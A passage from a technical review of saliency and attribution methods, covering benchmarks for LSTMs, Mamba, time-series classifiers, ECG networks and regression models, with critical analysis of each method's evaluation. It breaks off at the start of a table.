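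Ding and Koehn base this lenient rule on the intuition that singular nouns before a verb should be important when a model predicts a singular verb. Poerner and colleagues used both rules and also scored wrong predictions separately. When the LSTM predicted a verb with the wrong number, LRP's top word was a noun of that same number in 52 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for random scores and 19 percent for the gradient norm. This is good evidence that LRP identifies the words the network relies on even when its prediction is ungrammatical.

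But even a rule that accepts any noun can be too strict. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is also a clue that the verb should be plural. Poerner and colleagues concede that such cases distort the absolute scores, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds only if the cases affect all methods equally. When a network relies on "few", an accurate method loses a point, while one that tends to highlight nouns may gain one.

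A more direct check would be to change one noun at a time in "children with the telescope". If changing "children" to "child" switches the prediction to singular, and changing "telescope" to "telescopes" leaves it plural, the network is using the subject. Neither agreement study includes this check in its score.

### Mamba and other recent recurrent designs

Recurrent networks have returned in a new form. Mamba, introduced in 2023, updates its hidden state $h_t$ and computes its output $y_t$ by

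$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network recomputes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from each input, so they act much like the gates of an LSTM. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that they cause similar problems. The words' gradient-times-input scores should add up to the output, but in Mamba they do not.

One reason is that Mamba multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In the simplest case, the output is $x \cdot x$. When $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the derivative is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the correct total. MambaLRP treats half of this product as a constant, which brings the total back to 9. It also treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, which is the same idea as giving an LSTM's gates no relevance. Without that step, its score on photographs fell from 4.715 to 0.144.

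The removal test gives random saliency a score of about zero. On sentence pairs, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 0.989, SmoothGrad 0.486, Integrated Gradients 0.453 and gradient times input −0.039. With 2.8 billion parameters, MambaLRP scored 0.899, but SmoothGrad dropped to −0.747, far below random. SmoothGrad had been the best method for Ding and Koehn's transformer, so its success there did not carry over to Mamba, although the two tests also differ.

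Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and had a Mamba model retrieve it. The words MambaLRP scored highest were in the passkey. The researchers warn that in more realistic texts a model may produce the right answer from irrelevant material, and that checking only the answer would not reveal this.

MambaLRP did much worse on a task where the relevant input is known. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained Mamba models to copy a sequence, so each output token has one known source. They scored each method on how well it ranked the source token above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the first version of Mamba, MambaLRP scored 0.40. A method that rewrites Mamba's calculation as a form of attention scored 0.84, and the best variant of their own method, LaTIM, scored 0.88. On Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.98.

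Pitorro and Treviso designed the winning method, just as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed the winner of the removal test. Still, MambaLRP's below-chance score is hard to reconcile with its clear lead in the removal test. Perhaps it finds the words that matter for a classification but not the exact source of a copied token. Mamba also mixes each token with its neighbours before the recurrent step, so some of the scores could fall on tokens near the source instead of the source itself.

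The latest comparison again tests methods by removing parts of the input. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image network that scans a picture in four directions. When the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, the adapted method scored 4.16 on the smaller of two networks, compared with 3.88 for MambaLRP and 2.54 for the better version of Integrated Gradients. When they were replaced with blurred pixels, its lead over MambaLRP almost disappeared.

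Kakati and Puhan also checked their scores for the network's internal parts. Their method attributed 30 percent of the output difference to the recurrent memory, but when they stopped the memory from carrying information forward, the output rose instead of falling. Scores that add up exactly to the output can therefore still fail to predict what would happen if a part were removed.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) still includes subject-verb agreement among its benchmarks, but it scores components of the model, such as attention heads, instead of input words. There is less evidence for other recurrent designs. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the attention-based approach to two of them, RWKV and Griffin. Researchers do not yet seem to have published a comparable test of saliency methods for xLSTM, a recent successor to the LSTM.

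## Time series with known informative moments

A bedside monitor may record a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure every hour. A doctor looking at a saliency map of these readings wants to know which hour and which variable mattered. For text, finding the right word is enough, since a reader doesn't need to know which component of the word's vector was important. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested whether saliency methods can find both the moment and the variable in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They planted signals at known places in artificial series, so a network that classifies the series correctly must have used at least part of the signal.

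### How the benchmark works

Each series is a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. The background readings come from one of seven random processes, such as Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves or an autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before. Ismail and colleagues added 1 to every reading in one block of the grid if the series belonged to the positive class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the negative class. They combined ten block layouts with the seven backgrounds to make 70 data sets.

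| Layout | Informative steps | Informative variables at those steps | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box | 30 | 30 | 36% |
| Small middle box | 15 | 15 | 9% |
| Rare time | 6 | 40 | 9.6% |
| Rare feature | 40 | 6 | 9.6% |
| Positional (two layouts) | 20 | 20 | 16% |

The box and rare layouts each have a fixed version and one in which the block moves from series to series. In the positional layouts, the class depends on the signal's position, not its value. The sizes come from a follow-up paper, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021). According to the original paper, the signal in the rare layouts covers less than 5 percent of the grid, which doesn't fit these sizes.

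Ismail and colleagues used an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters slide along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with more than 95 percent accuracy. The six gradient-based methods they tested were vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs. The model-agnostic methods were occlusion of neighbouring readings, ablation of single readings, Shapley value sampling and permutation, which swaps a variable's values between series.

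To score a map, they selected readings in descending order of saliency until they held a given percentage of the total saliency. They then replaced the selected readings with newly sampled background noise and measured the network's accuracy. Each replacement value resembles values in the training data, but no training series contained half a box.

Precision and recall correspond to the two coverage scores for images, but here each reading counts in proportion to its saliency $R$. With $S$ for the selected readings and $G$ for the informative ones,

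$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{S \cap G} R}{\sum_{S} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{S \cap G} R}{\sum_{G} R}$$

Suppose a selection contains readings with saliency 6, 3 and 1, and only the first two are informative. A third informative reading, with saliency 1, is outside the selection. Weighted precision and recall are both 9/10, while simple counts would give 2/3 for each. The weighting is sensible for precision, but it can raise recall when the saliency map gets worse. If the missed informative reading had a saliency of 0, recall would rise to 1.

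Ismail and colleagues repeated the calculation for selections containing 0 to 100 percent of the saliency and reported the areas under the resulting curves. They also scored time steps and variables separately, counting a step as informative if any variable carries the signal there. They generated random saliency by shuffling the scores of a randomly chosen method.

### Results by network and method

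The 2020 paper shows most of its results only as plots, but the 2021 paper gives numbers for the gradient-based methods. This table shows the area under the precision curve minus the area for random saliency, averaged over the ten layouts.

| Network | Vanilla gradients | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Gradient SHAP | DeepSHAP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.083 | −0.097 | −0.088 | −0.098 | −0.110 |
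| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.214 | 0.040 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.263 | 0.088 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.061 | −0.040 | 0.069 | −0.014 | −0.018 |

Ismail and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the network matters more than the method. Every method has better precision than random saliency on the TCN and worse precision than random on the plain LSTM. But recall is better than random in all but one of the 24 combinations, with the largest margin, 0.202, for DeepLIFT on the TCN.

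They also saw no clear difference between saliency methods, including gradient-based and model-agnostic ones. The later results don't quite support this, since vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad score far below the other four methods on the TCN and on the LSTM with input-cell attention. The 2021 appendix describes transformers as the hardest network to interpret, but in the same paper the plain LSTM has lower precision and recall than the transformer with every method.

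The absolute numbers in the two papers are not comparable. In the 2020 paper, DeepSHAP had a total precision area of 0.344 for the TCN on the middle box. In the 2021 paper, it beat random saliency by 0.365 on what should be the same test, a margin larger than the entire 2020 area.

On the TCN, accuracy fell fastest when Ismail and colleagues masked the readings chosen by vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad, the two methods with the lowest precision. They concluded that a steep drop in accuracy does not show that a method has found the informative readings.

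### The right moment but the wrong variable

Most methods were better at finding informative time steps than informative variables. Within an informative step, they tended to give high scores to nearly all 50 variables, including those that carried no signal. Recall for variables was therefore very high and precision very low. In the rare-time layout, the maps highlighted the correct six steps but did not separate the 40 informative variables from the other ten.

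This could be a fault of the methods or of how a network takes in the data. To find out which, Ismail and colleagues gave the same grids to an ordinary convolutional network as images, and the maps then distinguished informative readings from the others. The researchers also reshaped 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits into different time series for the TCN. The map was readable when a digit was a single variable with 784 steps, but harder to interpret with two variables and 392 steps, or 28 variables and 28 steps. The methods seem to fail when a network treats time and variables differently, although the mathematical reason is still unknown. Ismail and colleagues don't recommend treating every series as an image, because the network's accuracy often suffers.

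### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any saliency method. It measures how much the whole saliency map changes when part of the input is set to zero, and does this for time steps before it looks at single variables:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X_{\text{without step } t})\big|$$

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X_{\text{without variable } i \text{ at step } t})\big|$$

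The final score of variable $i$ at step $t$ is $\Delta_t \cdot \Delta_{i,t}$. To save time, TSR calculates $\Delta_{i,t}$ only for steps where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, and gives all other steps a score of zero. (The formula in the published algorithm removes variable $i$ from every step, but the accompanying words say only step $t$, which also fits the stated cost.)

A toy model with three variables and four steps shows how this works. Let $S_t$ be the sum of the three readings at step $t$, and let the output be

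$$f(X) = \big(\tfrac12 S_1 + \tfrac12 S_2 + S_3 + \tfrac12 S_4\big)^2$$

The patient has a fever at step 3, and all other readings are close to zero, their normal value.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Blood pressure | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Vanilla gradient, same for all three variables | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
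| Change in the map without this step, $\Delta_t$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 | 0 |
| TSR score, pulse | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| TSR score, temperature | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| TSR score, blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The sum in brackets is 2, so the gradient is 4 for each reading at step 3 and 2 for each of the others. The gradient map therefore scores the right step highest but gives all three variables the same score. Removing step 3 reduces the sum and every gradient to 0, which changes the map by 30 in total. Removing any other step changes it by at most 1.5, so with a threshold of 10 only step 3 remains. At step 3, removing the temperature changes the map by 30, while removing the pulse or the blood pressure changes it by 1.5. Multiplying these changes by the 30 for step 3 gives final scores of 900 for temperature and 45 for each of the other two variables.

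In this example, gradient times input would also have found the temperature, with a single backward pass. TSR with vanilla gradients also depends on the model being nonlinear. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so removing a reading doesn't change the gradient, and every TSR score is zero.

In the benchmark, TSR with vanilla gradients did better than the three unrescaled methods in the comparison. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the TCN, with the improvement over vanilla gradients alone in the last row.

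| Method | Middle box | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| TSR with vanilla gradients | 0.399 | 0.335 |
| Improvement | 21% | 49% |

This is a real gain, though a score of 0.399 still means many mistakes. The comparison covers one network and two layouts. Ismail and colleagues show example maps for other networks and methods, and these mostly improve, except with SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP.

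TSR takes a lot of computation. With $T$ steps and $N$ variables, it needs $T$ extra saliency maps for the steps and another $N$ for each step above the threshold. For a 50-by-50 series, this is 300 maps if a tenth of the steps pass and 2,550 if all of them do. If the underlying method is Integrated Gradients, each map takes dozens of gradient computations. A faster version scores each step and each variable once over the whole series and multiplies the two, which takes $T + N = 100$ maps. But it cannot represent a series where pulse matters in the morning and temperature in the evening, because it would highlight both variables at both times.

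### Why an LSTM's map can lose the early steps

Saliency maps for the plain LSTM often highlight the wrong moment as well. On the middle box, precision with vanilla gradients was 0.280 below random, although the network classified 99 percent of the series correctly. Precision that far below chance implies a systematic error, probably that the scores concentrate in the last steps, which contain only noise in this layout.

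Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already described this problem. After dropping terms that shrink quickly, they approximate the factor by which each step multiplies the returning gradient as

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $c_t$ the memory cell, $o_t$ the output gate, $f_t$ the forget gate and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. None of these terms can exceed 1. If the product is 0.9 at every step, about 35 percent of the gradient survives ten steps and 0.5 percent survives fifty. The approximation probably overstates the loss, since along the memory cell itself only the forget gate applies at each step. Still, early inputs fade unless the forget gates stay very close to 1.

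A faded map might also mean that the network has forgotten the early inputs. Ismail and colleagues tested this on 100-step series with a signal in the early, middle or late part. They scored the maps by weighted Jaccard similarity, a version of IoU for continuous values. The score compares the map with the absolute values of the input, including noise, so even a perfect map would score well below 1. Accuracy is in brackets.

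| Network | Early signal | Middle signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The early signal provides little evidence about saliency methods, because the plain LSTM was hardly better than guessing and may not have used the signal at all. The middle signal provides convincing evidence, because the network must have used it to reach 98.6 percent, yet the map shows no trace of it.

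### Changing the network instead of the explanation

At each step, an LSTM with input-cell attention receives mixtures of all the inputs so far, combined with learned weights, instead of only the current input. The gradient can then go from the last step to any earlier input without passing through every hidden state in between. When Ismail and colleagues added the attention only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer but still faded.

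A further test used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, where the network had to identify which task a person was performing. Some recordings ended with a rest period, and networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet over 70 percent of the plain LSTM's most salient readings came from the rest period. Removing these readings lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the readings ranked highest by the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 percent. The plain LSTM therefore depended on readings that its own saliency map had not ranked highest, which is strong evidence of vanishing saliency on real data.

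Saliency-guided training keeps the architecture but changes how the network learns. For each training input $X$, the procedure computes the gradient and replaces the $k$ features with the smallest gradients with random values, which gives an altered input $\tilde X$. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

where the first term is the usual classification error and the second measures how far the output changes. The network therefore learns to give the same answer without the low-gradient features, and their gradients should move towards zero.

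On the TCN, this raised the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.233 above random to 0.291 above random, the best result in the 2021 comparison. On the plain LSTM, Ismail and colleagues report that the preference for late steps disappeared in a test with early, middle and late signals. But over the ten layouts, the LSTM's precision with Integrated Gradients rose only from −0.083 to −0.024 relative to random. They also report that recall improved for the transformer and precision did not, but their averages show that recall fell for four of the six methods and precision fell for five.

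In an example with small photographs, the method increased training time from about 47 to 155 minutes. It also uses twice the memory. The user must choose $k$, which ranged from 2 to 90 percent of the input across the benchmark. The right choice depends on how much of the input is irrelevant, which the user often hopes to learn from the map.

Both repairs explain a different network from the original. This is fine for someone about to train a model, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know why its existing model made a certain prediction.

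### Do synthetic series predict results on real data?

The planted signals may favour methods that multiply the gradient by the input, or by its difference from a reference input, because informative readings are larger in magnitude on average. Adding or subtracting 1 gives them a mean absolute value of about 1.17, compared with 0.80 for Gaussian background noise. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP methods all multiply in this way, and they were the four best methods on the TCN.

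In real data, the important readings can have small values. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 gradient-based methods on convolutional networks that detect four heart conditions from electrocardiograms. Clinical guidelines state which part of the heartbeat a cardiologist should inspect for each condition. This is a nearly flat part of the curve for atrioventricular block and ischaemia, and the tall spike for the two kinds of bundle branch block. The table shows how much of the saliency fell in the recommended part, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

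| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| LRP with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP appear to work very well when the evidence is in the spike, but they fail for ischaemia, where it is in the flat part. Nine of the 13 methods were worse than chance for at least one condition. The SIGN variants, which use the sign of the input instead of its size, stayed above chance for all four conditions. A ranking based on synthetic series with large signals would not have predicted these results. However, the test measures plausibility, because guideline regions are a form of human annotation.

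Newer synthetic tests also qualify the finding that maps work well for a single variable. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted level shifts, pulses, waves and trends in single-variable series of 150 steps. The two classes differed only in the strength or length of the signal. They tested three methods on two convolutional networks: vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. In seven of eight data sets, the maps located the stronger or longer signal better than the weaker or shorter one. In the eighth, maps for the longer signal were close to random.

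The networks may have recognised the weaker class partly by the absence of a strong signal, in which case no particular moment contains all the evidence. Baer and colleagues also found only weak correlations between these scores and the results of a removal test, which agrees with the 2020 result that accuracy can drop steeply even when precision is low.

In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, Baer (2026) also warns that planting a signal can change the average or spread of a whole series, and a network might use that difference as a shortcut. Real signals may not have a location in time. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) give the example of heart rate measured by a wearable device, where the useful information is the frequency of a wave. Even a perfect score for every time step would be hard to interpret in that case.

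People already use TSR on real data. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with Integrated Gradients for sequences of lung scans and cites the earlier work for the quality of its maps. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) objects that TSR still gives a flat map of separate scores without grouping them into meaningful patterns.

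Recent papers that propose alternatives to Integrated Gradients also report problems with it. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), Integrated Gradients marks unnecessarily large areas of a synthetic series, while the paper's own method finds the planted peaks. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods on four synthetic and three real data sets and reports that its own model located the important moments 11 percent better than the alternatives. That figure covers all seven data sets together and does not show whether LSTMs are still harder to explain than TCNs. The studies of heartbeats and single-variable series used only convolutional networks. The ranking of architectures therefore still depends on the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, but the newer results give good reason to doubt that benchmark's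 ranking of methods.

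## Explaining a predicted number instead of a class

The networks in the time-series benchmark choose between two classes. Many networks for sensor data instead predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or the output of a wind turbine, and their saliency maps are harder to interpret. A class score has a natural direction, because a higher score always means more evidence for the class. In a two-class network it also has a natural zero, the decision boundary where the predicted class changes. A predicted price of 1,200 dollars has no such direction or zero, because it is not evidence for anything and no particular price separates one answer from another.

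### Compared with what value?

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that the user must choose a reference value, a number to compare the prediction with. For example, the question "Why does this item cost 1,200 dollars?" is incomplete, but adding "instead of the usual 1,000" gives it a definite answer. The reference value is an output of the network, unlike a reference input such as a black image. Every reference input implies a reference value, which is the output the network produces for it.

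Their main example is an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and it sells for the higher bid. If the selling price is compared with zero, both bidders deserve credit, since either one alone would have raised it far above zero. Shapley values, with absent bids set to zero, give them 650 and 450. But if the seller would have kept the item for anything less than 1,000, the seller wants to know where the extra 100 came from, and all of it came from the first bidder.

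If one instead trained a classifier to tell prices above 1,000 from prices below it, the saliency scores for its output might reveal little about how much money each bidder added. Many different functions cross zero at the same price, and one that flattens out soon after 1,000 would hardly differ between a sale at 1,100 and one at 2,000.

Regression has an advantage over classification because the scores can have the same unit as the prediction. For a model that predicts age, an explanation can assign a number of years to the region around the eyes. This requires scores that add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value, which rules out vanilla gradients. Rescaling could give any map the right total, but Letzgus and colleagues think the result would be unlikely to show the true contributions.

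### Making a method use the reference value

Subtracting 1,000 from the network's output doesn't change the explanation. The gradients stay the same, and the Shapley values are still 650 and 450 because they depend only on differences between outputs. To explain the prediction relative to 1,000, the method needs a reference input for which the network outputs 1,000. There are usually many such inputs, and the choice affects the result. The Shapley values are 100 and 0 with reference bids of 1,000 and 900, but 150 and −50 with reference bids of 900 and 1,000, although the network outputs 1,000 for both references.

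Another option is to keep the original reference input and explain a clipped function:

$$g(x) = \max\big(0,\; f(x) - \tilde y\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the reference value. In the auction, this gives 100 and 0, as it should. It works only when $\tilde y$ lies between zero and the prediction, and the clipping can introduce a bias of its own.

LRP does not use a reference input, and changing the constant in the last layer hardly affects its map. Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies. The first retrains a copy of the network to predict the difference from the reference value. The second rewrites the last two layers so that the largest activations, which represent coarse effects, cancel against the reference value. The rewritten network computes exactly $f(x) - \tilde y$.

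They tested both on five small data sets with 4 to 13 features, using Shapley values of the clipped function as the standard. Compared with multiplying all the original LRP scores by one factor, rewriting the layers lowered the average error by more than 22 percent, and retraining lowered it by 17 percent. On Boston house prices with the highest reference value, however, even the rewritten network's error was 61 percent of that of random scores with the correct total. The test also measures agreement with another saliency method, so its value depends on whether Shapley values and clipping are good choices.

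The effect is easy to see in photographs of faces. Letzgus and colleagues trained a convolutional network on about 20,000 faces to predict age, and explained its predictions relative to ages 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, all facial features had high scores relative to age 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did relative to age 80. In a baby's photograph, the hat gained importance as the reference age rose, perhaps because the network did not distinguish it from white hair. These examples come from three hand-picked pictures, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

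For molecules, the researchers used a network that predicts the energy needed to pull all the atoms apart. Chemists expect much of this energy to be in the bonds, and more of it in double bonds than in single ones. With a reference value of zero, the atoms received most of the scores. After the researchers retrained the network with a reference based on the average energy per atom, the bonds stood out and stronger bonds were easier to tell from weaker ones. But this clearer map explains a network that behaves differently from the original, at least on distorted molecules. When the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network predicted 2.46.

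### The area between the curves

In a removal test, removing important features should lower a class score, but it may correctly raise or lower a predicted price. The final prediction also depends on the values that replace those features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) adapted the test to regression, and *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) uses a version called the area between the curves (ABC).

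The test starts with an input $x$ and a comparison example $x'$, a real example from the data whose output is near the reference value. It replaces the $d$ features of $x$ with those of $x'$, one at a time, in order of their saliency scores. The output moves from $f(x)$ to $f(x')$ along some curve. A straight line between the same endpoints represents a random order:

$$\ell_k = f(x) + \frac{k}{d}\,\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)$$

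where $k$ is the number of features replaced so far. The ABC is the area between the curve and this line. The researchers compute it once with the highest scores first and once with the lowest first, add the two areas, and divide by the distance between the input and the comparison example, presumably the difference in their outputs. Higher values are better.

Suppose a house has a predicted price of 260 (in thousands of dollars), made up of a base of 200, 50 for the location and 10 for a garden. The comparison house has a predicted price of 200. Replacing the location first gives 260, 210, 200, while the straight line runs through 260, 230, 200. The gap of 20 in the middle forms a triangle with an area of 10 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Replacing the garden first gives 260, 250, 200 and also an area of 10. Dividing the sum of the areas by 60, the difference between the two predicted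 prices, gives an ABC of 0.33. The line is the average of the two orders here because the contributions add up. In a nonlinear network, a random order can deviate from the line.

XpertAI explains a predicted number one range at a time. With ranges 50 wide, an output of 120 splits into 50, 50 and 20, and a saliency method explains only the parts the user cares about. Shifting and clipping the output is enough for Integrated Gradients, but LRP needs extra layers trained to reproduce the split.

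For their most detailed test, they turned digit recognition into regression. They gave each image of a handwritten 4, 5 or 6 a position from 0 to 1, based on the digit and how far it leaned, and trained a convolutional network to predict that position. The table gives the ABC when the image and the comparison example come from the same range.

| Number of ranges | LRP, plain | LRP with XpertAI | Integrated Gradients, plain | Integrated Gradients with XpertAI |
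|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

Plain Integrated Gradients scores more than twice as high as plain LRP, and higher than LRP with XpertAI in every row. LRP did better than Integrated Gradients in the hybrid-document and agreement tests on an LSTM. The reversal may be due more to the reference input than to regression, because Integrated Gradients started from the average image and plain LRP had no reference input.

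On four other data sets, XpertAI raised the ABC by 2.5 to 19.8 percent for LRP and by 1.9 to 10.6 percent for Integrated Gradients. Letzgus and colleagues report that XpertAI helped LRP much more, but Integrated Gradients gained more on the California house price and diabetes data. In another of the four data sets, which contains ratings of Spanish red wine, price was by far the most important feature when plain Integrated Gradients was used to explain the ratings of excellent wines, but it hardly mattered when XpertAI was used to compare those wines with merely good ones.

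The wind turbine experiment is more convincing because it does not rely on removing features. It used two years of data from a real turbine, with added losses of the kind that occur when a turbine does not quite face the wind, so the true size of each loss was known. Plain LRP systematically overestimated the losses, while LRP with XpertAI came much closer on average.

Hama and colleagues compared more methods on two data sets. KernelSHAP was the most accurate overall but very slow to compute, and Integrated Gradients was nearly as accurate and much faster. They also found that Integrated Gradients has difficulty with yes-or-no features such as "has a garden", because it has to evaluate the network for values between 0 and 1, which no real house has.

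### Contributions that cancel

Several ABC scores in the table exceed 1. If the researchers divided by the difference in outputs, this can happen only when the output leaves the range between the two endpoints, which means some features raise it and others lower it. Such opposing effects are common in regression and can make a removal test misleading.

Another house has a predicted price of 200. The base is 200, the good location adds 50, and the age of the building subtracts 50. Replacing the location with an average one lowers the prediction to 150, and then replacing the age as well returns it to 200. The total change is zero, although each feature alone moves the price by a quarter. A test that measures only the final output would show no effect from either feature.

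The full curve does show that they matter. The line stays at 200, while the output dips to 150 in one order and rises to 250 in the other, so each order has an area of 25. But the last step fails because it divides by the difference between the endpoints, which is zero.

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, deal with cancellation by ranking features by the absolute values of their scores. BEExAI is a software package for testing saliency methods on tabular data, with a benchmark of about 50 regression and classification data sets. To see why absolute values help, suppose the house also has a garden worth 5, making its price 205. Ranking by signed score puts location first, then garden, then age. Keeping the top two features gives 255, which is 50 too high. Ranking by absolute value puts location and age first, and keeping them gives 200, only 5 too low. Sithakoul and colleagues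 saw the same pattern in a model of diamond prices. When they removed features in order of signed score, the output changed a lot at first, little in the middle, and a lot again at the end, when they reached the features with large negative scores.

They also use the absolute value of the change in output, since a rise in the predicted price after a feature is removed is as informative as a fall. For a classifier they keep the sign, because if removing a feature raises the predicted class's score, that feature was evidence against the class.

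Absolute values lose the direction of each contribution. A new house in the same location might gain 50 from each feature and be priced at 300, yet it would get the same scores for location and age as this house. A buyer who wants to know why a house in such a good location costs only 200 needs to see that its age lowers the price. Absolute scores also don't sum to the features' combined effect on the price. Those for location and age sum to 100, but replacing both features leaves the price unchanged. It would be better to rank by absolute value and report the signed scores next to the ranking.

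Faithfulness correlation, one of the benchmark's own measures, replaces random groups of features and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in output. If the scores are absolute values, a perfectly accurate method gets the wrong sum whenever a group contains contributions of opposite sign.

The table gives the results for a neural network that predicts diamond prices from nine features. The comprehensiveness metric removes the top 30 percent of features, and the sufficiency metric keeps only those. Infidelity adds random noise to the input and compares the change in output with the change predicted from the scores.

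| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.884 | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.784 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
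| Vanilla gradients | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.098 |

Vanilla gradients rank last on three measures but first on infidelity, probably because of the formula for infidelity. It multiplies each score by the size of the noise, which makes sense for a derivative but not for a contribution, where the method has already multiplied by the feature's value. The differences in infidelity are also tiny.

Sithakoul and colleagues replaced features with zero, reasoning that a neural network would then predict a value near zero, though a network with bias terms may not. If it does, the explanation compares a diamond's price with that of the cheapest diamond in the data, because they rescaled the prices to run from 0 to 1. Few customers want to know why a diamond costs more than the cheapest one. A different replacement value might also change the ranking of the methods, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025)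 argues for images.

### A weather model small enough to check

Explanations of a predicted price have no correct answer to compare them with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a preprint, found a partial way around this by training a network on a system with known equations. The system, Lorenz-63, is a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

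$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x\,(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Its state circles in one of two lobes, shaped like butterfly wings, and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe the state enters next, which is why weather researchers use the system to study unpredictability.

The emulator is a fully connected network with three hidden layers. It receives the three variables and forecasts their values 0.25 time units later. Its forecasts explain 99.99 percent of the variance in the test data. Since it has three inputs and three outputs, every saliency method returns nine scores for each state. Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods, counting three versions of LRP, and sorted them into families. For each family, they applied a similar formula to the true equations instead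 of the network.

| Family | Methods | Counterpart from the equations |
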